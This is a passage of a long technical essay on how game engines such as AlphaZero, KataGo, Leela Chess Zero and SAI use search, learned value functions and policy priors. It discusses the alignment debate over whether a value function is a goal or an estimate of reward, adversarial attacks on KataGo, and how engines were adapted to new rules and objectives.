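AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, and it also used rollouts, so it was possible to remove the parts one at a time. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between the resulting versions, with the same machine and five seconds per move for each:

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
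| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

The version with only the policy network did no search and chose its moves from the network's probabilities. It still won 55% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 400,000 simulations per move.

Of the three parts, removing the policy network weakened the program most, by 813 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 1% against the full program. The comparison understates the value network's importance, because rollouts also estimate who will win and could partly replace it. The 813 points likewise measure only the difference between a good prior and a crude one, because the versions without the policy network still had a prior from a much simpler model that matched small patterns of stones.

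These numbers don't directly measure how much an out-of-date prior would weaken an engine's play. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and chess about 35, so a chess engine has less to gain from a good prior. But an out-of-date prior can be worse than a crude one, because it steers the search away from particular moves. If the prior in the example had been 0.5 for each move, the search would have tried B on its second simulation.

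AlphaGo Zero allows a cleaner comparison between a network and the same network with search. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185. Without search, always playing the move with the highest prior probability, it was rated at 3,055. Search therefore added 2,130 points, but the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

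That searchless player never uses the value output. A programmer could replace the output with a perfect estimate of something else, and the player would make the same moves and keep winning at Go. If the engine did search, the new value would influence its moves more the longer it searched.

To change the prior too, the programmer would have to rerun the self-play loop with the new scores. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Starting from the old weights might be quicker, since the network would already have useful features for describing a chess position, but the noise and the new values would first have to overcome the old priors. Features don't carry over to every task, though. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that AlphaZero trained for chess cannot play Go well, even though the search and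 the training method are the same.

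## Whether AlphaZero's value function is a goal or an estimate

AlphaZero's search favours positions that its value function scores highly, and training fits those scores to the final results of games. The value function might therefore be an estimate of AlphaZero's chances or the thing AlphaZero pursues. As long as the scores are accurate, both descriptions predict the same moves. They differ when a score is wrong, because correcting it would help AlphaZero towards its existing goal if the value function is an estimate, but would change the goal if the value function is the goal.

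### Three positions

The dispute began with a 2022 essay about *reward* by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. Reward is the number that a learning algorithm uses to score behaviour, and in AlphaZero it is the final result of the game. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this need not produce a system that seeks reward. An AI that gets reward for putting trash away may learn to aim for a tidy room and not care about the button that delivers the reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose getting the reward over doing the task when it can't do both.

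His essay mainly concerns learning methods that don't search, but he extends the conclusion to AlphaZero. He accepts that a system would optimise reward if most of its "optimization power" came from searching directly on the reward. In AlphaZero, he says, most of it comes from the learned evaluator, so the whole system may pursue something that accompanied reward during training, such as capturing pieces.

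Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks this is wrong. He describes the network as a cache of the search, storing roughly what a longer search would have found. A cache may contain errors, but adding one to a function doesn't change which function the program computes. If the search runs for long enough, it reaches the real ends of games and the network's errors no longer matter. He concludes that AlphaZero's target is the final result, and that it would sacrifice pieces or even lose on purpose if that brought more reward.

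Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, says that a planning system is trying to maximise its learned value function while it plans, because it usually scores possible futures with that function. AlphaZero uses the real result only when a game is about to end. With enough training, the learned value function might approach the reward, but this depends on the algorithm and the environment.

Byrnes expects a general AI to act in a changing world, where it has far too many possible actions to explore and can't undo some of them. If the AI had a vague idea for a new kind of microscope, a learned value function could score the idea, but Byrnes can't imagine how anyone would write a reward function to do so.

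### When a proven result meets an estimate

Gwern's argument relies on AlphaZero's backup step. Suppose White can play A, which the network scores at 0.9 for White, or B, which is worth 0.2. Black has an unlikely-looking reply to A that gives checkmate. The first ten simulations through A evaluate the position after A and nine other replies, and all of them return 0.9. The eleventh tries the mating reply and returns the actual result, −1. Mate is the best possible result for Black, so nearly all later simulations through A follow the same reply:

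| Simulations through A that end in mate | Average value of A for White |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.19 |
| 10 | −0.05 |
| 90 | −0.81 |

After six mates A's average is below B's, and the search soon turns mostly to B.

AlphaZero never deletes the ten mistaken scores but only averages them with later ones. Some other programs record proven results separately. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) describes a method from 2008 that marks parts of the tree as solved once they have an exact result. *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (2022) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each position. With bounds, finding one mate would be enough to fix A's value at −1, because Black needs only one such reply.

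In either design, the game's result prevails over the 0.9, as it should if the 0.9 is an estimate. This can happen only if a simulation reaches the end of the game. If Black's mate were thirty moves away, every simulation would probably return another estimate, and A might keep its high score.

Training on the results of complete games provides another check. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) contrasts this with a method that fits each position's score to the scores one move later, so most estimates are checked only against other estimates. AlphaZero's check also has a weakness, because it plays against copies of itself. If neither copy finds the refutation of a bad move, the side that played it wins, and the network learns to score the move highly.

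### What convergence requires

The errors disappear completely only if the game tree is finite, the search keeps returning to every move, and the search budget is unlimited. Kocsis and Szepesvári published a convergence theorem in 2006 for UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search with a different exploration term from AlphaZero's. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the theorem applies to problems with a finite horizon. After n simulations, the expected error in the value is at most proportional to log(n)/n, and the chance of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero.

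Later authors were more cautious. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) says only that the 2006 paper "claimed" the property. It explains that a rigorous proof is hard because the value of a position depends on the simulations below it, and the search keeps changing where it runs them. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, reports that analysis of a modified UCT gave an error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many.

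AlphaZero's own rule falls outside these theorems. As *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) points out, its exploration term grows with √N, where N is the total number of visits, while the term in the proven rule grows with √(log N). An informal argument suggests that AlphaZero's search would converge anyway. Suppose a move has prior P and is worse than the best move by Δ. The search visits it until its exploration term has shrunk to about Δ, which gives roughly

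visits ≈ c · P · √N / Δ

With c fixed at 1.25, P at 0.1 and Δ at 0.5, the bad move gets about 7 visits out of 800 and about 560 out of five million. The move keeps getting visits, so the search can still correct a mistaken estimate of it. Its share of the visits shrinks towards zero, and so does its distortion of the average. The same reasoning applies at every position from the end of the game back to the root, as long as no prior is zero.

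No real search comes close to the amount of computation required. Even a proof that skipped as many lines as alpha-beta does with perfect move ordering would have to cover about 10^60 of Shannon's 10^120 lines of play, which would take AlphaZero more than 10^47 years.

Play also doesn't have to improve steadily as the search approaches the limit. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) studied artificial games in which every position is either won or lost and a parameter sets how often a wrong move throws away a win. They proved that in games where every wrong move throws away a win, UCT can choose worse moves when it searches more, even with a perfect evaluation function. The proof requires an exploration constant of about 6,000 for a search of 800 simulations. A constant that large spreads the search so widely that the averages for good and bad moves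 become nearly equal.

AlphaZero's constant is nowhere near 6,000, but the experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on such extreme settings. The games also have something in common with chess, where more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning in 40 to 50% of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled.

Convergence therefore shows what AlphaZero would do with unlimited search. How closely its actual moves match this depends on how quickly the errors shrink, which is an empirical question.

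### Giving up points to secure a win

Gwern also cited the behaviour of Go programs, which often gave up territory when ahead to make the win safer, and took large risks when behind. This makes sense for a player whose reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the first move, even though its average margin is 0.45 points and the second move's is 5.

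*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) gives this as the reason why programs of the AlphaGo type often won by small margins. The follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), measured the habit. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, played 200 games against a weak network and won them all. Two strong amateurs then examined a random sample of 20 and found that only 11 were free of suboptimal moves by the winner. In a sample of 20 wins by SAI, a program that can aim for high scores, 18 were. (KataGo, a later program, gives some weight to the margin as well as to winning.)

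These games are good evidence that Leela Zero didn't pursue territory, even though territory and winning usually go together. That counts against Turner's suggestion that the system might pursue a side effect of success. But Turner also listed winning among the things a trained system might pursue instead of reward, and sacrificing territory is consistent with that. Byrnes's position predicts the same moves as Gwern's, because the learned value function estimates the chance of winning and ignores the margin. To distinguish a reward from an estimate of it, we need positions where the estimate is wrong.

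### Games with known answers

In small games, researchers can compare the network's scores with the exact values. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) did this for every legal position in tic-tac-toe in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. Their AlphaZero played optimally, yet many of its value estimates were badly wrong. The largest possible squared error is 4, as when the network is certain of a loss in a won position, and a cluster of errors was above 3.5. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

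The value output also sometimes contradicted the policy prior, predicting a loss in positions where the prior favoured the winning move. Grupen and colleagues trace this to the formula used in training, which has no term that compares the two outputs. They let the value function choose some of the moves in training games and added rotated or mirrored copies of positions that the network had scored inconsistently, which together reduced the disagreement by up to 76%.

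During play, the search hid both kinds of fault. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adds that the policy network plays suboptimally when it chooses moves without search. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so the search can often reach the end of the game and correct the network. If AlphaZero simply pursued high scores from its value function, errors this large should have led it into lost positions. Gwern's argument is most convincing in this situation.

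The evidence from Connect Four, which lasts up to 42 moves, is mixed. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) added tree search during play to an evaluator that had learned the game without it. Against one opponent, the win rate rose from 91% to 99%.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero's moves with those of a perfect solver. Over 60 games of self-play from three training runs, 78.5% of its moves were among the solver's best, against 59% in positions reached by random play. Every self-play game contained at least one mistake, and the first came, on average, around the second move.

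The 78.5% figure may understate how well AlphaZero played, because the solver scores faster wins higher and could count a slower win as a mistake, although AlphaZero's reward treats the two equally. But AlphaZero also made real errors, since the value of the position moved back and forth between won, drawn and lost in a sample game.

The same researchers tested Chomp, in which players take squares from a grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. The solver here ignores how quickly a move wins. AlphaZero found every winning move in sample games on two square boards, but on rectangular boards of 9×10 and 10×11 it matched the solver only 61% and 47% of the time. Its play on the rectangular boards became consistently correct only late in the game, when few squares were left. We would expect this if the search corrects the network once it can reach the end of the game.

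Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training targets for the policy prior and left the search and the value targets unchanged. AlphaZero now played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 board and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four it still played none perfectly, although its match rate rose to 85%. AlphaZero could evidently play better with the same search if it had a better prior, which ordinary self-play had not produced.

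### The attacks on KataGo

Go is much too large for a solver, but an opponent can look for positions that a program misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the copy's replies.

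The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Human amateurs can easily beat this attacker, but it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

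KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. New attackers beat every version:

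| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | no search | 100% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
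| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI. Some of the other figures are rough because the two largest searches were tested in only 50 games each and the 17.5% comes from 40 games.

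Gwern objected to using these attacks as evidence against planning, because systems that don't plan tend to be even more vulnerable. The table supports his objection, since the attacker won less often when KataGo searched more, against each version tested at several search budgets. But additional search reduced the errors very slowly. Increasing the undefended KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, only lowered the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

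For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the attacks place the capture too many moves ahead for the network to detect. The moves that lead to it might then score so badly that the search rarely examines them.

A goal of building rings could explain why KataGo's score collapsed as a ring was about to be captured, but it would not explain why the score had matched its forecast of winning in other games. The simpler explanation is that KataGo's network wrongly evaluated the ring as safe and corrected the evaluation when the capture was close. Byrnes is still right about how KataGo chose its moves. Until the correction, it selected moves that kept its estimated chances of winning high, and those moves lost the game.

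Training on results also left some errors uncorrected. After each round of defensive training, KataGo could handle the attacks it had trained on but lost to variants that humans find no harder to answer. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn what happens to rings of stones. Every training game provided a final result, but too few games contained the positions that would have exposed the error.

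### Training on the score alone

In *AlphaZeroES*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) tested whether the value output has to be an estimate. They kept the search and the network of an AlphaZero variant but replaced its training. Their method makes small random changes to the network's weights, plays with the altered networks and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored best. This trains the whole system, including the search, directly on the final score.

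This worked better than the usual training on all five tasks Martin and Sandholm tried, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and finding short routes through a set of cities. They suggest that good performance may not require the value and the prior to be consistent, and that consistency may be harder to learn.

Under this training, the value output can be any number that makes the search choose well. If adding 0.3 to the value of every position near a wall led to better routes, the training would keep the change, even though the values would then predict the score less accurately. Such an output isn't quite an estimate, and it is hard to describe as a goal because the system obtains more reward by distorting it. Martin and Sandholm did not report how accurate the values were. They used very small networks, eight simulations per move and tasks without an opponent, and a search that short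 depends heavily on the network. A search with millions of simulations would reach more final scores, so distorting the values would help it less.

### Which disagreements are verbal

Much of the argument is about what "optimise" means. Gwern uses the word for the result that AlphaZero's choices approach as its search grows, Turner for whatever contributes most to its present choices, and Byrnes for the number that its search compares while planning. Turner acknowledged that he and Gwern might be using the term differently. All three could agree on every step of AlphaZero's computation and still disagree about what it optimises.

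Turner's own test would give different answers at different points in a game. In the opening, almost every simulation ends with an estimate, but a few moves before the end, almost all of them reach a real result, so AlphaZero is searching directly on the reward. If a programmer reversed only the scores for finished games, a trained AlphaZero would behave like Shannon's program with its king term reversed. It would play the opening to win, as Byrnes's description implies, and would start playing to lose once the search could reach the end, as Gwern's implies.

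In ordinary AlphaZero, the value function is better described as an estimate than as a goal. Final results override it in the search and correct it in training, and its known errors look like misjudged positions. AlphaZero's goal, in the sense of the outcome its choices steer towards, is to win, though it can still steer into a loss when its estimates are wrong.

The remaining disagreement is about systems that can't check their estimates in this way. Go has a fixed end and an exact score, and a program can try a disastrous move on a simulated board without harm. Turner pointed out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence assume a learner that tries everything, and that an AI that did this in the real world would quickly destroy itself. Byrnes's inventor of microscopes may also have no final position to score.

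Results, even partial ones such as a failed experiment, can correct the system's estimates, so Gwern's argument still partly holds if any arrive. Without them, more search only compares the estimates with one another. A persistent error would then affect the system's behaviour just as a different goal would, and an observer might be unable to tell from that behaviour which of the two it had.

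## What had to change when engines were given other objectives

The pawn-keeping Stockfish is hypothetical, but programmers have adapted real engines to new games, handicaps and scoring systems. Some changed a single setting, and others trained a new network from random weights.

### Changed rules and changed objectives

A programmer who adapts an engine to a new game may have to change its world model, its objective or both. The world model has to change if the new rules alter which moves are legal or what position results from a move, and the objective has to change if the rules alter how a finished game is scored.

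*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) studied nine variants of chess. Eight change the legal moves, for instance by banning castling or letting pawns step sideways. The ninth, Stalemate=win, keeps the moves of ordinary chess but changes the result of a stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. The player who forced the stalemate wins instead of drawing. For an engine, this changes only the objective, because only the scores for finished games need editing.

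In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, and a player who can capture must do so. The second rule lets players force the opponent to take their pieces. Ordinary chess has no such rule, so an engine's success at antichess gives only weak evidence of how well it could lose an ordinary game on purpose.

### Fairy-Stockfish: the same search with a new evaluation

Fabian Fichter began Fairy-Stockfish in 2018, after experiments with versions of Stockfish that each handled only certain variants. Fairy-Stockfish keeps Stockfish's search and supports many chess-like games, including antichess. Users can add their own games by describing the rules in a configuration file.

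The evaluation is less general. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler published example settings for pawn-sideways chess and torpedo chess, in which pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board. Both settings run the same program file but load different evaluation networks. The chess site PyChess also has users download a separate network for each variant. These networks are optional, and without one the engine uses a cruder evaluation.

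Some of the search's shortcuts also need checking. Stockfish tests many positions by having the player to move skip a turn. If that player is still doing very well, the search drops the line, assuming that a real move would have been at least as good as skipping. In antichess this assumption often fails, because the only legal move may be a capture that the player would much rather avoid.

*Chess Variant Engines*, a list of such programs, ranks Fairy-Stockfish as the strongest open-source engine in many variants. The ranking compares it with other variant engines, most of which have had far less development than Stockfish, so it doesn't show how much strength Fairy-Stockfish loses by using a borrowed search. The release notes for the version that introduced the networks list gains of more than 100 Elo in antichess, losers chess and horde chess, separately from the gains due to networks, which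 suggests that the engine had originally played well below its potential.

### AlphaZero: a new network for every variant

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for each chess variant, with the same search and training settings, for a million training steps per run. They wanted to know how each variant would play out between strong players, and reusing what AlphaZero had learned from ordinary chess could have distorted the results.

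The results give some idea of how much a changed objective alters the policy prior. From each network's priors, the researchers estimated how many different openings of 20 half-moves it treats as plausible:

| Variant | What changes | Plausible openings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-castling | moves | 1.0 trillion |
| Ordinary chess | | 2.6 trillion |
| Stalemate=win | objective | 4.0 trillion |
| Pawn-sideways | moves | 685 trillion |
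| Pawn one square | moves | 82,400 trillion |

Stalemates happen near the end of a game, yet the network trained on Stalemate=win already has different priors in the opening moves from the network trained on standard chess. Some of this difference may be chance, since two training runs on the same game would also differ a little. Changing the objective alters these priors less than most of the changes to how pawns move.

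Suppose a programmer had instead kept the network for ordinary chess and changed only the score for stalemate, so that it counted as a win for the side that forced it. With White's king on d6, a white pawn on e7 and Black's king on e8, White can give stalemate by moving the king to e6, and the search would find this win at once. But ten moves earlier, the old value function would still rate many such endings as draws, because against good defence they were draws in all its training games. The engine could therefore fail to win a won game by exchanging into the wrong ending.

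Training on ordinary chess gives a prior no information about when a newly added move is good, because the move was never legal. In the pawn-sideways games, sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all moves.

The retrained engines pursued their new objective. In Stalemate=win, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues caution that this figure is inflated because both stalemate and mate counted as wins, so AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have given mate. The engines' strength is harder to establish, because there were no other strong players of these variants to compare them with. The researchers relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, and assumed that all the networks were of similar strength.

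### Leela Chess Zero: settings first, then new networks

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Since 2019 its network has predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, where AlphaZero's predicts a single number. Separate chances let a user change the value of a draw without retraining. If W, D and L are the three chances and d is the value of a draw, the score of a position for White is

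W + d · D − L

In ordinary chess, d is 0. In Armageddon, a tie-break format in which White has to win and Black needs only a draw, d is −1. The first row below uses figures from an example in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), and the second row is invented:

| White's move | Win | Draw | Loss | Score in ordinary chess | Score in Armageddon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
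| first | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.281 | 0.114 | −0.210 |
| second | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.400 |

The engine plays the second move in ordinary chess and the first in Armageddon. This is retargeting in the strict sense, because the rules, the search and the network stay the same.

The setting worked less well than the developers had hoped. It had little effect on the engine's choice of openings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). The developers also found that White's chances of winning from the starting position were too slim in Armageddon games between strong engines. Another likely cause is that the engine's win, draw and loss forecasts are for ordinary games, in which both sides accept a draw when they can't win. These forecasts leave out the risks White would take if it had to win. The developers also tried a training run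 using only Armageddon games.

The 2023 release added a more elaborate setting called *contempt*. The user enters the difference in rating between Leela and its opponent, and the engine adjusts the chances of a win, draw and loss accordingly. Contempt changes only the forecast of how well the opponent will play. The rules, the objective and the policy prior stay the same. Because the prior is unchanged, the developers advise users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions. This confirms in practice that an old prior delays the effect of new values, although the delay here is short, since Leela's first bot for odds games searched about 25,000 positions per second.

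In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. If an engine is a knight down and its evaluation assumes an equal opponent, every move looks losing and gets nearly the same score. Contempt makes the evaluation allow for a weaker opponent's mistakes, so some moves score better than others. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) describes a bot that used an ordinary network and settings that assumed a rating of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human. The developers estimated that it would perform at about 2600 in games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. The settings did not suit every handicap. In earlier tests, Leela had played reasonably without a rook and a knight but poorly without a bishop.

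After about a year of this, volunteers began to train networks for particular odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained existing networks further on knight-odds games. The games were between an engine that imitated strong human players and Leela with contempt, which took less work than training a network.

In an unofficial match of 18 games, the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, which is 83% of the points. The best earlier result at these odds and this time limit was 33%, scored by another engine, Komodo Dragon, over three matches with grandmasters. The engines and opponents were different, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the training. But *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, an account by a member of the project, describes the specialised networks as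 much stronger than Leela with contempt alone.

A network trained for one handicap can also work at a similar one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), written by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports on a bot that gives up its queen in return for the opponent's knight, using a network trained for rook odds. With three minutes per player, it scored over 86% in 300 games, most of them against strong titled players. With an extra second per move, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat it 20–14, and nobody else reached an even score. Kaufman thinks giving up two knights is a slightly larger handicap, but the bot for those odds does almost as well, which he attributes to its having a network trained for them.

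An odds game has the same legal moves and objective as ordinary chess and differs only in the starting position and the opponent. Training a new network for odds games still made Leela much stronger at them. So an engine's learned parts are fitted to the kinds of game it was trained on, as well as to its objective.

### SAI: a win rate for every handicap

Another approach is to train a network on many objectives from the start. Go suits this well because its score is a number. White normally receives *komi*, a bonus, typically 7.5 points, that makes up for Black moving first. If the komi is raised, Black needs a larger lead on the board to win, and if it is lowered, a smaller lead is enough. The legal moves stay the same, so a new komi is in effect a new objective.

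SAI, the Go program that can aim for high scores, predicts the chance of winning at every komi at once. Its network replaces AlphaZero's single value with two numbers, from which the program computes

win rate with x bonus points = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + x)))

Here m is the predicted final margin for the player to move, with the real komi included, and β is the network's confidence in that margin. A negative x is an imaginary handicap. Suppose β is 0.5 and the player can choose between a move that leads to a win by 12 points and one that leads to a win by 8:

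| Bonus x | Win rate after the better move | Win rate after the worse move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| −10 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

With no handicap, the two moves are almost equal. With a handicap of 10 points, only the better move keeps the player ahead. SAI therefore averages the win rate over a range of handicaps, and a setting called λ determines how far the range extends. At λ = 0 the program plays only to win, and at λ = 1 the range extends to the handicap that would make the game even. A user can change λ between moves without further training.

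The training first had to cover this range of targets. Games that start from an empty board with a very unfair komi are of little use for this, because one side is so far behind that the play becomes strange. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* describes a solution called branching, in which the program takes a position from a finished game where one player was far ahead, changes the komi until the chances are even, and plays on from there. The researchers could not get accurate margins without branching.

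SAI's policy prior does not depend on the handicap, because the network does not receive the komi as an input. In two test positions on a 7×7 board, the player to move had several winning moves, and the prior favoured a familiar-looking cut that won by one point less than the best move. Raising λ made the networks choose the best move more often. On a board this small, the search could overcome the prior.

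On a 9×9 board, SAI also won a game against Oh Chimin, a player of professional level, with six points of extra handicap.

### KataGo: the objective as an input

KataGo's network receives the komi as an input, so its value and policy prior can both depend on the komi. SAI's developers had considered this design. They expected it to help the prior adapt but worried that it would make the predicted margin less reliable.

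*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists the other inputs, some of which describe the rules, such as whether a player may capture their own stones and which repeated positions are illegal. These inputs affect the world model, while the komi affects only the objective. A user can change the rules or the komi by entering a different number, and the next search will use values and priors that fit the new game.

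For a final margin of x points on a board of width b, KataGo's search tries to maximise

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards extra points, and c sets its weight, which was 0.5 at the start of training and 0.4 later. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects. On a full board of width 19, with c at 0.4 and an expected win by 20 points, the formula gives:

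| Final margin | Win term | Points term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.21 | −1.21 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 |

KataGo assigns the same value to a certain 20-point win as to a gamble that wins by 30 points about 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. The arctangent flattens far from x₀, so 40 extra points are worth little more than twice as much as 10, and KataGo gains little from pursuing enormous wins. The final margin is unknown during a search, so the program averages the second term over the margins that its network predicts are likely.

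Training KataGo's network to predict the score and the owner of each point on the board also made it better at winning. When Wu removed the outputs for these predictions, KataGo was 190 Elo weaker after the same amount of self-play. He suggests that the predictions help the network locate its mistakes, whereas a lost game shows only that something went wrong.

A programmer could use KataGo's ownership predictions for an objective it was never trained on, such as holding the top left corner even if that loses the game. The predictions would have the same weakness as Leela's draw chances, since they are for who will own the corner when both players play the usual game.

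### Where the trained range ends

KataGo can switch objectives immediately because it was trained on them. In most training games, the program drew the komi from a narrow range around 7, but in 5% of games it drew from a much wider range, between about −23 and 37. Values below −13 or above 27 should have come up in roughly 9,000 of the 4.2 million games in Wu's main run. In another 5% of games, Black could receive up to three free moves, usually with the komi adjusted to compensate. Wu later explained in the forum thread *AI Training* that newer versions estimate a fair komi, vary it, and make a small share of games deliberately unfair.

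Elom0 had proposed the opposite, training with no komi so that the network would be neutral towards every komi value. A network trained that way might predict the final margin well, but its training games would not include a player who needs an extra eight points and has to take risks to get them.

The formula for the komi input works for any number, but the network was trained on only some komi values. In kill-all Go, Black starts with 17 to 20 stones and must keep the entire board, while White tries to make a single group that survives. For Black, this is equivalent to ordinary Go with a komi near 360. KataGo divides the komi by 15 before passing it to the network, so the input would be about 24, compared with about 2.5 at the top of the wide range. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a volunteer instead modified the program and trained a KataGo network further for this game.

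Board size is part of the rules rather than the objective, but networks are similarly limited by the sizes they trained on. KataGo's official networks trained on boards up to 19×19, and they start to play nonsensically when the sides are more than 30 points long. A volunteer spent months training one of them on larger boards, and the resulting network wins virtually every game against the official ones at those sizes. The decline can also be gradual. KataGo's developers expect another network, trained only on boards up to 15×15, to be weak for a program on 19×19 but perhaps still strong by human amateur standards.

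Further training can also narrow the range of positions a network can evaluate. After a few months of training only on 9×9 boards, one network became among the strongest at that size but lost its ability to evaluate positions on other sizes. Even within its range, a network can be badly wrong, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Correcting the rules in an engine's code does not correct what its network learned from the old rules. Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developers fixed a mismatch between the program and the Japanese rules on certain repeated captures. They warn that networks trained before the fix may still misjudge such positions, so both the program and the network have to be up to date.

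### The changes in order of cost

| What people changed | Example | What they kept | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A setting, after training on many objectives | SAI playing with a handicap | everything | beat a professional-level player while giving six points |
| A setting, after training on one objective | Leela in Armageddon | everything | little effect on its openings |
| A setting, after training on one objective | Leela with contempt at knight odds | everything | estimated rating of about 2600 |
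| The rules and the evaluation | Fairy-Stockfish | most of the search | strongest open-source engine in many variants |
| The network, by further training | Leela's odds networks | the search and the starting weights | 83% against a grandmaster at knight odds |
| The network, from random weights | AlphaZero on nine variants | the search and the training method | strong play, with no other engine to measure it against |

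The order reflects how much work is needed when the objective changes. SAI and KataGo required work in advance. KataGo's main training run took 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors, and its designers had to decide beforehand which quantities a user might want to vary. For a single new objective, further training could well take less work than building a network that handles a whole family of them.

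People also sometimes did more training than they needed to. Tomašev and colleagues could have started each variant from the weights for ordinary chess, and the odds networks and the kill-all network suggest that this would have saved work. How much it would have saved probably depends on the variant. A network for Stalemate=win could keep nearly everything the ordinary chess network had learned about how pieces move and attack, and would mainly have to revise how it evaluates endgames.

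## MuZero: whether a learned world model can serve a new objective

Programmers wrote the rules of the game into every engine described so far, and those rules served as the world model, so changing the objective left it intact. An AI that acts outside board games would have to learn most of its world model, and its training objective might affect what it learns. DeepMind's MuZero is a useful case because it keeps AlphaZero's search but learns the model the search uses.

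### How MuZero learns its model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function takes the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, and turns them into a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers.
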